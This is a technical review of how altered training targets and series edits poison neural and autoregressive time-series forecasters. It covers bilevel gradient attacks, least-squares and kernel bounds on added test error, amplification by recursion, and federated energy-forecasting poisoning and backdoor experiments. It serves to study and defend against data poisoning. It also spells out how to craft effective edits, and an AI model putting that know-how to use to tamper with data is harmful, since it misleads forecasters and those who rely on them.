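# Altered training targets in neural time-series forecasting: how they change test error, and how to detect them

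## How forecasting models get their targets, and who could alter them

Time-series forecasting predicts a quantity's future values from a record of its past values. Grid operators forecast electricity demand this way, and traders forecast gas prices. A forecasting model, whether a one-line formula or a large neural network, learns from examples that each pair a stretch of past values with the value or values that came next. Those later values are the model's training targets. They come directly from the record, so nobody has to label them by hand, as people label photographs for an image classifier. Anyone who can change the record, or the examples cut from it, can therefore change what the model learns. Security researchers call this poisoning when it is deliberate.

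The example throughout is a company for sale. Its profits over the last six quarters, in millions, were 10, 12, 11, 13, 12 and 14. A buyer wants to forecast what the company will earn next.

### Windows, targets and horizons

Autoregression means predicting a value from the values just before it in the same series. To fit an autoregressive model, the buyer cuts the series into windows. Each window holds L past values as input and the next H values as targets, where H is the horizon. With L = 2 and H = 1, the six quarters yield four windows: 10, 12 → 11; 12, 11 → 13; 11, 13 → 12; and 13, 12 → 14. Neural forecasters get their training examples the same way. *TimeGuard* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice of sliding the window along the series, keeping every overlapping pair of history and future, and training the model to minimise its average error over all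 the pairs.

The buyer now needs a rule that turns inputs into targets, and a very plain one will do:

forecast = latest value + θ × (latest value − the value before it)

The model learns only one number, θ (theta), which is how much of the latest change carries on into the next quarter. The gap between the observed target and the prediction in each window is the residual, and training picks the θ that minimizes the average squared residual, called the mean squared error. This θ equals the sum of each window's latest change times the change that followed it, divided by the sum of the squared latest changes. For the six quarters, that is (−2 − 2 − 2 − 2) / (4 + 1 + 4 + 1) = −0.8. Because the profits zigzag, the fitted model predicts that most of a rise will be reversed a quarter later. Its mean squared error on the four windows is 0.9, against 2.5 for simply repeating the latest value, and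 its forecast for quarter seven is 14 − 0.8 × 2 = 12.4.

A neural forecaster has many parameters and no short formula for them, so training finds them by repeated small adjustments. It usually minimises the mean squared error, or otherwise the mean absolute error. The squaring matters for tampering because it gives one residual of 4 as much weight as sixteen residuals of 1.

If the buyer wants forecasts for two quarters instead of one, *A review and comparison of strategies for multi-step ahead time series forecasting* (Ben Taieb, Bontempi and colleagues, 2011) describes the main ways to produce them. A recursive forecast reuses the one-step model, treating each prediction as if it were an observation. Here quarter seven comes out at 12.4, and quarter eight at 12.4 − 0.8 × (12.4 − 14), or about 13.7. Errors in earlier predictions carry into later ones, and a model with two inputs has only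 predictions to work from by the third step. A direct forecast avoids this by fitting a separate model for each step ahead. A multiple-output forecast uses one model to predict all H values at once. *Stratify* (2024) also covers the schemes in between, which predict the horizon in blocks.

The choice of forecasting strategy determines what a target is. In the basic recursive scheme, the model is fitted only to one-step errors, as the survey *Forecasting* (2020) explains, so each target is a single number. A multiple-output model with H = 2 trains on three windows from the same six quarters (the first is 10, 12 → 11, 13), and each target is a pair. A false value affects the one-step rule that a recursive model learns, and the model applies that rule at every step of the forecast. In a multiple-output model, the same false value appears at different positions in successive targets as the window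 moves along the series.

### What non-i.i.d. means

*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) points out that learning theory has mostly assumed that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every example is drawn from the same fixed distribution, and knowing one does not help predict another. A time series usually breaks this assumption in two ways.

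One is dependence between observations. In the example, a rise in one quarter tends to be followed by a fall in the next. Cutting the series into windows adds more dependence, because the windows share numbers. Quarter three's profit of 11 is the target of the first window and an input to the next two. The windows would therefore not be independent examples even if the profits were independent random draws.

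The other is a distribution that changes over time. Profits averaged 11 over the first two quarters and 13 over the last two, so a model of the early quarters describes the late ones badly. (Six numbers cannot settle whether that is a lasting trend. Real series often leave the same doubt.)

It helps to keep the two apart, and the theory does. A large body of work drops independence and replaces it with mixing, which means roughly that observations far enough apart in time are nearly independent. That work generally keeps the fixed distribution, as *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) notes, and its results end up looking much like the i.i.d. ones. Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, drop both assumptions. They measure the changing distribution with a quantity called discrepancy:

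disc(q) = sup over f of ( E[f(Z_{T+1}) | Z_1, …, Z_T] − Σ q_t E[f(Z_t) | Z_1, …, Z_{t−1}] )

Here Z_t is the training example at time t, f gives the error of one candidate model on an example, and the q_t are weights on the past examples. Discrepancy is the largest gap, over all the models the learner might choose, between the expected error at the next step and the weighted average of the expected errors at each past step. It is zero when the data are i.i.d. and the weights sum to one.

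The discrepancy can also be zero for data that are far from i.i.d. Kuznetsov and Mohri give the example of a counter on a ring of numbers that steps down with probability p and up otherwise. Successive positions depend on each other, and unless the counter starts in equilibrium, its distribution changes over time. Yet the discrepancy is zero for models that forecast a weighted average of the two neighbouring positions, with weights summing to one, because every position is equally hard to predict. For a wider set of models, it is in general not zero. By this measure, how much a series has changed depends partly on the model used to forecast it, which makes it harder to tell genuine change from tampering by looking at the data alone.

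### Editing the series and editing the targets

*Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time* (Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a company being sold. The buyer will fit an autoregressive model to the company's past quarterly profits, and the seller wants the model to forecast high profits, so the seller has a reason to tamper with the data. The seller can move profit from one quarter to another without forging anything, by delaying some sales or changing the date of a large purchase. Parts of this can be legal.

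Suppose the seller holds back sales worth 1 million in quarter two and books them in quarter three. The series becomes 10, 11, 12, 13, 12, 14. The first four quarters still total 46, so they match the annual accounts. But sales now rise steadily over those quarters instead of alternating up and down, and the buyer's model learns θ = −0.25 instead of −0.8. Its forecast for quarter seven rises from 12.4 to 13.5, even though the two quarters it forecasts from, five and six, are unaltered.

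This is a series edit, a change to the recorded series before anyone cuts it into windows. The same value can be an input in one window and a target in another, so the edit changes inputs and targets together. Only the first and last few values of a series have a single role. Here, 10 and 12 are only inputs, and 14 is only a target.

A target-only edit changes a window's target after the series has been cut into windows, and leaves the inputs unchanged. For example, someone could open the buyer's prepared dataset and change the first window's target from 11 to 12.

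| | Honest data | Seller's shift (series edit) | Target-only edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 10, 12 → 11 | 10, 11 → 12 | 10, 12 → 12 |
| Window 2 | 12, 11 → 13 | 11, 12 → 13 | 12, 11 → 13 |
| Window 3 | 11, 13 → 12 | 12, 13 → 12 | 11, 13 → 12 |
| Window 4 | 13, 12 → 14 | 13, 12 → 14 | 13, 12 → 14 |
| Learned θ | −0.8 | −0.25 | −0.6 |
| Forecast for quarter 7 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.8 |

Both edits change the same single target by the same amount. The series edit has a larger effect here because it also changes inputs in three windows. It keeps the dataset consistent, whereas the target-only edit leaves quarter three as 12 in one window and 11 in two others. The seller's shift raises the mean squared error on the training windows from 0.9 to about 1.7, but the buyer has never seen the original figures and has nothing to compare that error with.

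Earlier work on poisoning regression treated changes to inputs and targets separately. Mei and Zhu let the attacker change only targets in 2015, while Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker change only inputs in 2018. Neither approach fits a seller who alters the raw series, as Alfeld and colleagues argued in 2019. They worked out the best edits to inputs and targets together for linear models fitted by least squares, assuming that the seller knows the buyer's whole procedure but can change the figures only by a limited amount.

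The edits a person can make depend on which part of the data pipeline they control. A company that reports its own figures can usually make only series edits. The same is true of someone who compromises a sensor or meter, and they can falsify readings only from the day of the compromise onward, because earlier ones are already stored elsewhere. A data supplier can rewrite the whole history before delivery, and can also make target-only edits if it delivers data already cut into windows. Otherwise, a target-only edit requires write access to the prepared dataset, which suggests an employee, a contractor or an intruder on the forecaster's own systems.

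### Attacks on a finished model

The alterations described so far affect training, but someone can also alter the inputs to a model that is already fitted. For example, if the buyer's model was fitted on clean data, with θ fixed at −0.8, and the seller misreports only quarter five, as 13 instead of 12, the forecast for quarter seven becomes 14 − 0.8 × 1 = 13.2. θ does not change, so the forecasts are sound again once the false quarter drops out of the inputs. An edit to the training data stays in θ and affects every forecast until someone refits the model on clean data. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also separates training-time attacks (poisoning) from deployment-time attacks such as evasion, where the attacker modifies a trained model's inputs.

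Nearly all the early work on attacks against autoregressive forecasters concerns finished models. Despite its title, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies changes to a model's inputs, not its training data. The forecaster applies a fixed, known linear model recursively, and the attacker alters the initial values to pull the forecasts toward a chosen series. In a test on 2014 US natural gas prices, the model used five past values to forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted two upward spikes and another wanted two dips, but both could only increase the past values, with a small limit on the total change. The first attacker produced both spikes. The second mostly produced the later dip but fell short on the earlier one, which a less restricted attacker could have produced.

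That dependence on what the attacker can do is the most useful point to apply to training targets, and the paper's other cases illustrate it well. A hacker with a network of infected computers can add false visits to a website's traffic, up to a daily limit, but cannot remove real ones. A paper mill can raise its electricity use by running heaters or lower it by cutting production, and either change costs it money. In practice, such values serve as both inputs and targets, because today's input is archived and becomes a training target when the model is next refit.

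In Chen and Zhu (2019), *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, the attacker acts step by step without knowing future values, and changes the underlying quantity itself rather than a report of it. Each attack is scored by the squared distance between the actual forecasts and those the attacker wants, plus a penalty for effort, so lower scores are better for the attacker. Planning ahead made a large difference in 50 synthetic trials, where the average score was 133.9 with no attack, 11.5 with the optimal attack, and 1,492 with a greedy attack that optimised one step at a time. On a model of US output growth from 1947 to 1991, the greedy attack did almost as well as the optimal one, scoring 3.23 against 3.03, compared with 6.87 for no attack (all in ten-thousandths). In a further synthetic test, an attacker who had to estimate both the environment and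 the forecaster from observation averaged 4.20, against 1.43 for one who knew them.

Neither paper shows how altering training targets affects a forecaster. Both keep the forecaster's coefficients fixed, so their results don't measure how far a false target would shift them. Both also measure success by how close the forecasts come to what the attacker wants, whereas what matters for a suspect training set is test error, the average error on unaltered data that the model did not train on. The forecasters they attack are linear models or linear approximations, so the results don't cover neural networks.

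### What an attacker may want

An attacker's crudest aim is to raise error everywhere, so that the forecasts are useless. NIST classifies this as an availability breakdown. The motive can be financial, since each party to a gas futures contract gains if the other forecasts badly. Test error measures this damage directly if the test data are clean.

The seller instead wants forecasts that are biased in one direction, and test error is a poor measure of that bias. If a model's errors, in millions, average zero and have a mean square of 0.9, adding a constant 0.5 to every forecast raises the mean square only to 1.15, which could easily be mistaken for the result of an ordinary bad year. The average signed error shows the bias clearly, because it rises from zero to 0.5.

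A backdoor is even harder to detect from a test score, because the attacker wants the model to forecast normally unless a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the recent values. Only then should it produce the false forecast the attacker chose. Backdoor poisoning requires control of some training data and some inputs after deployment, a combination that NIST finds in no other class of attack. An outsider would need a lot of access to do this, but a data supplier or someone who has compromised a meter already has that access if the supplier or meter provides both the history and the live readings.

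## Calculating how far altered targets can move test error

A false value affects training through the windows that contain it, so the first step is to count those windows. An autoregression of order d predicts one value from the d values before it, so each recorded value appears in d + 1 training rows, once as a target and d times as an input. With windows of L inputs and H targets, each value appears in up to L + H windows, L times as an input and H times as a target. Values near the ends of the series appear in fewer.

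These counts get large for neural forecasters. Suppose an hourly electricity record has 10,000 values and the model uses four days to predict the next four, so that L and H are both 96. The record yields 9,809 windows, and a single false reading enters 192 of them, about 2%. A target-only edit does not spread across windows in this way. Each window spans 192 consecutive values, so 52 false readings spaced 192 hours apart would put one in every window, although only half a percent of the record would be false. Anyone who quotes a poisoning rate should therefore say whether it counts readings or windows.

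### Refitting after a series edit

Alfeld and colleagues arrange the windows in a table called a Hankel matrix, in which each recorded value runs along a diagonal. For the company's six quarters of profit (10, 12, 11, 13, 12, 14) and an order of 2, it looks like this, with quarter three's profit in bold:

| Target | Latest input | Earlier input |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 12 | 13 |
| 12 | 13 | **11** |
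| 13 | **11** | 12 |
| **11** | 12 | 10 |

The seller controls six numbers, and the buyer fits a model to the twelve in the table. This model has one coefficient for each input, so θ is now a list of coefficients instead of the single number in the earlier example.

Alfeld and colleagues then pose the attack as a two-level problem. At the outer level, the attacker picks a list of changes δ to the recorded values, with a limit C on its overall size. At the inner level, the defender, who knows nothing of the attack, cuts the altered series into windows and refits the model:

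choose δ to minimise ½‖θ*(δ) − θ_target‖², with ‖δ‖ ≤ C

where θ*(δ) minimises ½‖X(δ)θ − y(δ)‖²

Here X(δ) and y(δ) are the inputs and targets after the change, θ_target is the model the attacker wants, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The outer level depends on the inner one because the attacker can judge a change only by the model the defender would then fit. *Analysis and Detectability of Offline Data Poisoning Attacks on Linear Dynamical Systems* (Russo, 2022) formulates attacks on data-driven control the same way, except that the outer level maximises whatever harm the attacker chooses.

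To improve a candidate change, the attacker needs to know how the score responds to a small change in each recorded value. The chain rule gives this gradient as a product:

gradient = (θ − θ_target)ᵀ × ∂θ/∂D × ∂D/∂δ

D is the Hankel matrix, (θ − θ_target) is the gap between the current model and the one the attacker wants, and ∂θ/∂D is how the fitted coefficients change with each entry of the matrix. ∂D/∂δ contains only zeros and ones, which mark where each recorded value appears. Alfeld and colleagues take a small step down the gradient, shrink δ if it exceeds the limit, refit the model and repeat. A defender can run the same calculation to estimate how far a given amount of tampering could move a model.

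They tested the method on 100 synthetic series of 100 values each, drawn from random stationary models of order 7 with noise of standard deviation 1. The limit C ranged from 0.25 to 2, equivalent to a typical change of only 0.025 to 0.2 per value. The attacker's desired models lay at distances of 1.294, 1.399 or 1.514 from the clean fit. At the nearest distance, the attacker's mean score (lower is better for the attacker) fell from 0.393 with the smallest limit to 0.294 with the largest. At the farthest, it fell from 0.722 to 0.580. Raising the limit eightfold therefore improved the score by only 20% to 25%.

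Alfeld and colleagues conclude that even the smallest limit let the attacker move the model by 0.911 on average, but they calculate this by subtracting a score from a distance. The score is half a squared distance, so 0.393 corresponds to a distance of about 0.89, and the model moved by roughly 0.4 from a starting distance of 1.294. Even 0.4 looks too large. They do not report the score without an attack, but extrapolating the four scores at the nearest distance (0.393, 0.369, 0.333 and 0.294) to a limit of zero gives about 0.42, whereas a distance of 1.294 implies 0.84. There is probably an error in the set-up or the table, so the differences between limits are safer to rely on than the total shift.

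The squaring also explains most of why the score rose faster than the distance to the desired model, which had puzzled them. Half the squared distance rises by 0.31 from the nearest group to the farthest, and the score with the smallest limit rose by 0.33.

### Least squares with altered targets

A distance between coefficients is not a test error. For a target-only edit, a little algebra gets from one to the other. Least squares fits θ̂ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. The edit replaces y with y + δ, where δ now lists the changes to the targets, and leaves X as it was. Subtracting the clean fit from the altered one gives

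Δθ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀδ

This is exact for an edit of any size, and doubling the edit doubles the shift. The term Xᵀδ multiplies each target's change by that window's inputs and adds up the results, so changes unrelated to the inputs mostly cancel out. XᵀX grows with the number of windows and with how much the inputs vary, so the shift is smaller when the model is fitted to a lot of varied data.

The company example is small enough to check by hand. Its one coefficient multiplies the latest change in profit, which is 2, −1, 2 and −1 in the four windows. Raising the first target by 1 raises the coefficient by 2 × 1 / (4 + 1 + 4 + 1) = 0.2, from −0.8 to −0.6, which matches the earlier refit. Raising the second target by 1 would lower it by only 0.1.

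Editing a series alters the inputs X as well as the targets, so the shift is no longer proportional to the edit. Russo shows that the error in the fitted coefficients equals the altered noise times a (pseudo)inverse of the altered inputs. Suppose each value in a series is 0.8 times the last plus noise, and someone raises one value by s. The apparent noise rises by s in the row where that value is the target. In the next row, where it is the input, the input rises by s and the apparent noise falls by 0.8s. Russo's bounds also show that the error can be larger when the inputs vary little. For example, a model fitted to a factory's record of months of steady running is easier to shift than one fitted to a record with many starts and stops.

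Now for the test error. Let e be the gap between the clean fit's coefficients and those of the best linear forecast. Let Σ be the second-moment matrix of the test inputs, which holds the average product of each pair of inputs. The gap adds eᵀΣe to the mean squared test error. After the edit the gap is e + Δθ, so the test error changes by

2eᵀΣΔθ + ΔθᵀΣΔθ

The term ΔθᵀΣΔθ is never negative, but 2eᵀΣΔθ is negative whenever the edit pushes the coefficients back toward their correct values. An edit can therefore lower test error as well as raise it, so a good test score does not prove that the targets are clean. To exploit 2eᵀΣΔθ, an attacker would have to know which way the defender's estimate is wrong, because otherwise the term averages to zero.

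The algebra also limits how much altered targets can raise test error. Suppose the clean fit is exactly right and the test inputs vary just as the training inputs do. Then ΔθᵀΣΔθ equals the mean squared change in the model's fitted values, which under least squares cannot exceed the mean square of the edits to the targets. If the root-mean-square edit is 0.1, one-step mean squared error can rise by at most 0.1² = 0.01, however the attacker chooses the edits.

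### A worked example

Suppose a series follows a first-order autoregression, or AR(1), in which each value is 0.8 times the previous value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Its values have a variance of 1 / (1 − 0.8²), or about 2.78, and a standard deviation of about 1.67. The defender has 1,000 training points, and for simplicity the coefficient fitted to the clean targets is exactly 0.8.

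Suppose someone adds 0.06 times the previous value to every target. The typical change is 0.06 × 1.67 = 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The formula gives a shift of exactly 0.06 in the fitted coefficient, so the defender fits 0.86. The residuals stay the same because the fitted values move with the targets. One-step squared error rises by 0.06² × 2.78 = 0.01, from 1 to 1.01, which is the most that any target-only edit of this size can add.

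Random changes of the same size move the coefficient by about 0.002 in either direction and add 0.1² / 1,000 = 0.00001 to the error on average, a thousandth of what the attacker's changes add. (With d coefficients, the average is roughly d times as large, as long as d is small compared with the number of windows.) Concentrating the change in a single target is also less effective. The squared changes in the example total 10, so the attacker could instead move one target by 3.16. Even in a window with an unusually large input of 5, that shifts the coefficient by 5 × 3.16 / 2,778, or less than 0.006. For a fixed total of squared changes, the dangerous edit to a linear model consists of small changes spread over many targets in proportion to the inputs.

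How much the edit raises the error depends on the clean fit, which the calculation assumed was perfect. With 1,000 points, the clean estimate typically misses 0.8 by about 0.019. The edit would raise the error by only 0.004 if the clean estimate were 0.781, and by 0.016 if it were 0.819.

A defender would struggle to notice any of these increases in a test score. With normally distributed noise and 1,000 test points, the measured mean squared error varies by about 0.045 between test sets by chance. Comparing the model with one fitted to clean targets, on the same test points, could reveal smaller increases, but the defender does not have a clean model.

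The edit raises test error more when the model forecasts further ahead. The recursive five-step forecast multiplies the latest value by 0.86⁵ = 0.470 instead of 0.8⁵ = 0.328. The difference of 0.143 adds 0.143² × 2.78, or about 0.057, to a clean five-step error of 2.48, an increase of 2.3%.

### Extending the calculation to neural networks

A neural network's forecasts generally have no exact formula, but those of a very wide network nearly do. Hu, Li and Yu (2019) summarise the argument in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*. Training a wide enough network barely moves its parameters from their random starting values, so the output is almost a linear function of the parameters. Minimising squared error then amounts to a linear regression with one feature per parameter. Each feature measures how much the output for a given input changes when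 that parameter changes.

The neural tangent kernel k(x, x′) multiplies the features of input x by those of input x′ and adds up the products. It is large when a training step on one input also changes the forecast for the other. Hu and colleagues show that a wide network, trained with a penalty on the distance between its parameters and their starting values, ends up predicting K(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹y. K holds the kernel for every pair of training windows, K(x, X) holds it for the new input and each training window, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (Hu and colleagues write λ² for this λ, and assume that the untrained network outputs roughly zero.) The prediction is linear in the targets, so a target-only edit changes it by

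Δf(x) = K(x, X)(K + λI)⁻¹δ

Each forecast is a weighted sum of the training targets, and the weights depend only on the inputs. A defender can therefore find which windows a forecast depends on most without relying on any of the targets. If each target is off by at most ε, the largest possible change in the forecast is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) use the same weights to certify image classifiers in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning*.

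In a network with H outputs, the formula applies to each output separately, using that output's column of targets. Changing only the third-step targets would therefore change only the third-step forecasts. A series edit is more complicated because the false value falls in a different column in each of H windows and also changes K, which the formula holds fixed.

The penalty weakens some edits much more than others. Any edit is a sum of patterns across the training windows, each with an eigenvalue μ of K, and the fitted values keep a fraction μ / (μ + λ) of each pattern. With λ = 1, a pattern with an eigenvalue of 100 keeps 99% of its size, while one with an eigenvalue of 0.1 keeps only 9%. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that networks learn patterns with large eigenvalues most easily. Edits that vary smoothly with the inputs are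 therefore likely to remain in the fitted values, while erratic ones mostly disappear.

Similar windows can also reinforce one another. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, works out the effect of m nearly identical training examples that all carry the same false target. If those examples dominate the prediction at a nearby input, they shift it by

false target × k₀m / (nλ + k₁m)

where n is the number of training examples, k₀ is the kernel between the nearby input and the cluster, and k₁ is the kernel within the cluster. (The penalty here is nλ because Granziol scales it by the number of examples.) With both kernels at 1 and nλ at 10, one false example shifts the prediction by 9% of the false target, ten shift it by 50% and a hundred by 91%. The effect grows in proportion to m at first and then levels off. Granziol's experiments use images, but overlapping windows from a slow-moving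 series also resemble each other closely, so the same build-up is plausible there.

### When the kernel formula holds

The formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and its error falls slowly with width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound proportional to (ln w)/√w for classifiers whose narrowest layer has width w, which shrinks only about fivefold as w goes from 100 to 10,000. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) derives a similar rate for a broad class of loss functions and finds that even a small penalty on the parameters keeps training close to the linear approximation.

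Overlapping windows may weaken the guarantee further. The bound in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) grows as the smallest eigenvalue of K falls. Nearly identical training inputs make that eigenvalue very small, and a forecaster trained on every overlapping window of a smooth series has many such inputs.

The bigger problem is that practical networks are often far from the wide limit, as Lavie and colleagues point out. Their features adapt to the targets during training, which is a large part of why they learn well. The kernel therefore also depends on the targets, so doubling an edit may not double its effect.

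Researchers have derived tangent kernels for some forecasting architectures. *Curse of Attention* (2024) defines one for an attention model of time-series forecasting, and *The Recurrent Neural Tangent Kernel* (2020) defines one for recurrent networks, which process a series one value at a time. In classification tests, the recurrent kernel's accuracy often differed widely from that of trained recurrent networks. It scored 90% on the Fish dataset, where three such networks scored 24% to 38%, but 57% on a dataset of finger-bone outlines, where the best network scored 76%. These tests don't concern forecasting or altered targets, but the gaps are large enough that a defender should treat the kernel formula as a first estimate and check it by retraining the actual network on deliberately altered targets.

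### What can amplify a small edit

The mean square of the edits is an upper bound on the increase in test error, assuming one-step forecasts, test inputs that vary like the training inputs, and far more windows than coefficients. Real forecasting often violates at least one of these assumptions.

Recursion breaks the first. Moreira (2026), in *The Granularity Paradox*, writes the h-step error from a coefficient that is off by Δφ as φʰy − (φ + Δφ)ʰy, where φ is the true coefficient and y the latest value, and concludes that even a small Δφ makes long forecasts diverge exponentially. That is true only if the fitted coefficient is larger than 1 in size. In the worked example it is 0.86, and the damage peaks at about five steps and then fades:

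| Steps ahead | Clean squared error | Added by the edit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.028 | 1.7% |
| 5 | 2.48 | 0.057 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 2.75 | 0.036 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 2.78 | 0.004 | 0.1% |

For a more persistent series with a true coefficient of 0.97, the same shift of 0.06 raises the fitted coefficient to 1.03, and the forecasts grow instead of settling down. At 50 steps, the edit adds about 290 to a clean squared error of 16. It therefore makes sense to check how close the fitted model is to instability before considering the size of an edit.

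*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this amplification. It treats the h-step forecast as a function of the one-step coefficients and measures how steeply the forecast changes with them. For a small coefficient error, the added h-step error is roughly the added one-step error times an amplification factor. In the AR(1) example, that factor is (h × 0.8ʰ⁻¹)², or about 4.2 at five steps, so the predicted increase in error is 0.042. The true increase is 0.057, because a shift of 0.06 in the coefficient is too large for the approximation to be exact.

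Green and colleagues derived the factor for ordinary sampling error, but a small edit shifts the coefficients in the same way. The formula matched their simulations of order-2 autoregressions well when measurement noise was small, and less well as that noise came to dominate.

For a neural network, the amplification varies with the input. *A Multi-Plant Machine Learning Framework for Emission Prediction, Forecasting, and Control* (2026), a study of cement plants, approximates the error several steps ahead as a sum of one-step errors, each multiplied by the model's sensitivity to its inputs at every later step. A network can damp errors in calm conditions and magnify them in volatile ones, so an average over the whole test period may hide the largest increases in error.

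A direct five-step forecast in the AR(1) example stays under the usual ceiling, so a typical change of 0.1 in its targets adds at most 0.01 to test error, compared with 0.057 for the recursive model. Recursion can still be a good choice overall. Green and colleagues compared the two approaches on two-step forecasts of ETTm1, a public dataset from an electricity transformer, using a tiny network and 50 training runs. The recursive forecasts had lower average test error, although their error varied more between runs.

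A change in the test inputs can amplify the effect of an edit even at one step, because Σ in the formula ΔθᵀΣΔθ describes the test inputs. If the values in the AR(1) example spread to twice their training range after the model goes into use, the squared error added by the edit at one step rises from 0.01 to 0.04. The increase can be much larger with several inputs. Suppose a model uses the last two values of a slow-moving series, and the difference between them had a standard deviation of only 0.1 in training. Changing the training targets in proportion to that difference, by a typical size of 0.1, shifts its coefficient by 1. If the series later becomes jumpy and the difference has a standard deviation of 1, the edit adds 1 to the squared error, a hundred times the 0.01 ceiling.

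Theory for kernel models suggests the same, though it covers random noise, not deliberate edits. *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) bounds the error of kernel regression when no input is more than B times as likely in testing as in training. For a fixed penalty, one part of the bound grows in proportion to B, and the part due to noise grows at most that fast. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (2021) finds that harder shifts raise total error, but that models with many more parameters than training examples are less affected.

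That last finding complicates the common worry about networks large enough to fit their targets exactly. Hu and colleagues note that without a penalty, a wide network reproduces every training target, including false ones. Lavie and colleagues call the overfitting benign if forecasts between the training points stay accurate, tempered if they are roughly right but clearly worse, and catastrophic if they are wrong nearly everywhere. The catastrophic case occurs when the model has roughly just enough parameters to fit the data, and test error falls again as more parameters are added.

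That peak can be sharp in linear regression. Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 windows with independent, normally distributed inputs of equal variance, and the targets are altered by random changes of size 0.1. The changes add about 0.00001 to the test error if the model has one coefficient, 0.01 if it has 500 and 1.1 if it has 990. With 10,000 coefficients, they add only about 0.001 if the model uses the smallest coefficients that fit the altered targets exactly.

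Benign overfitting offers little protection against an edit that follows a simple pattern, though, because the model learns that pattern too. A penalty does not help much either. In the AR(1) example, the real process contributes 0.8 times the previous value to the altered targets, and the edit adds another 0.06 times that value. Adding a penalty of λ = 100 to the least-squares fit shrinks both coefficients by the same proportion, from 0.8 to 0.77 and from 0.06 to 0.058.

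## How much damage experiments on neural forecasters have measured

Experiments on neural forecasters have measured far larger increases in error than the 1% or 2% in the AR(1) example. But the researchers also altered far more of the data, and by larger amounts. Several changed the inputs, so their results do not isolate the effect of altered targets.

### Household energy forecasts

In *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) tested models that several households train together. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data, and a central server averages the copies' parameters into a shared model. The server never receives the data, so it cannot check the data for tampering.

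Small neural networks used half-hourly meter readings from 20 Australian households, taken between 2010 and 2013, to forecast each household's electricity use, solar generation and net demand (use minus solar generation). Each pair of households trained a shared model. One household altered every value in its own energy series and the other left its data clean, so half of each model's training data was false. The test error below is for the households with clean data.

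The altering household made either random or generated changes. The random changes were drawn uniformly between −γ and γ, with γ set to 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 on the scale of the normalised data. The generated changes stayed within the same limits but came from a second neural network, trained to raise the error of a stand-in forecaster. Sievers and colleagues call this a generative adversarial network (GAN), but they left out the network that a GAN normally uses to distinguish generated data from real data, which pushes the output to look realistic. Without it, only a small penalty on the size of the changes pushed them to look natural.

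They also ran what they call a backdoor attack, which altered only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30. The trigger is the time of day, so it recurs daily without further action by the attacker. The attack raises error during those hours but doesn't produce a chosen false forecast, so it is closer to poisoning confined to part of the day. The table shows how much the honest households' error rose, measured over the whole day for poisoning and within the two-hour slot for the backdoor.

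| Forecast | γ | Poisoning, generated | Poisoning, random | Backdoor, generated | Backdoor, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | 0.3 | 41% | 10% | 19% | 6% |
| | 0.6 | 93% | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| | 0.9 | 131% | 41% | 48% | 18% |
| Electricity use | 0.3 | 20% | 4% | 7% | 9% |
| | 0.6 | 26% | 14% | 8% | 13% |
| | 0.9 | 46% | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| Net demand | 0.3 | 25% | 7% | 13% | 17% |
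| | 0.6 | 49% | 22% | 17% | 21% |
| | 0.9 | 27% | 27% | 26% | 24% |

The 131% figure for poisoning and the 48% figure for backdoors both come from solar forecasts with generated changes at the largest scale. The median of the nine results is much lower, at 41% for generated poisoning, 20% for random poisoning, 17% for generated backdoors and 15% for random backdoors. The increase in error also depended on the network's design. In the 131% case, error rose by 152% for a plain feed-forward network and by 109% for a mixture of experts, which blends the outputs of several sub-networks.

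These percentages refer to the root mean squared error. In terms of mean squared error, the 131% rise is a factor of about 5.4.

Sievers and colleagues write in their abstract that generated changes were consistently more effective than random ones, but in their backdoor results, random changes did more damage in five of the nine comparisons. For poisoning, generated changes clearly did more damage in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the other. The tied case is also odd because raising γ from 0.6 to 0.9 cut the damage to net demand forecasts from 49% to 27%. They report the spread between households but not between repeated training runs, so it is hard to say how much of this is chance. They also give the worst backdoor result as 48% in one place and 45% in another, which suggests that gaps of a few points mean little.

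These changes are all large compared with the forecast error. Random changes at γ = 0.9 have a root mean square of 0.52, nearly eight times the clean solar forecast's error of 0.067, and even at γ = 0.3 they are about two and a half times that error. In the AR(1) example, by comparison, the typical edit was a tenth of the clean error. Adding such large values at every time step would also make a solar panel appear to generate power at night, which anyone looking at the data would notice unless the attacker corrected for it.

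The backdoor was not always well hidden either. The generated changes raised error outside the two-hour slot by only 2% in forecasts of electricity use, but by 25% in solar forecasts, a large enough increase to show up in an ordinary accuracy score.

The share of false data made a large difference. When five households trained together instead of two, with one attacker among them, the largest increase in solar forecast error fell from 131% to 35%, and the corresponding increase for electricity use fell from 46% to 1%. Giving less weight to model copies that did badly on trusted data cut the 131% increase to 2%. The same method reduced the increase caused by random changes to the electricity-use data only from 20% to 17%.

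The damage also disappeared when the honest households retrained the shared model on their own clean data. Their errors in forecasting electricity use were then 11% lower than those of the clean shared model, so the percentages in the table compare an attacked model with a fairly weak baseline.

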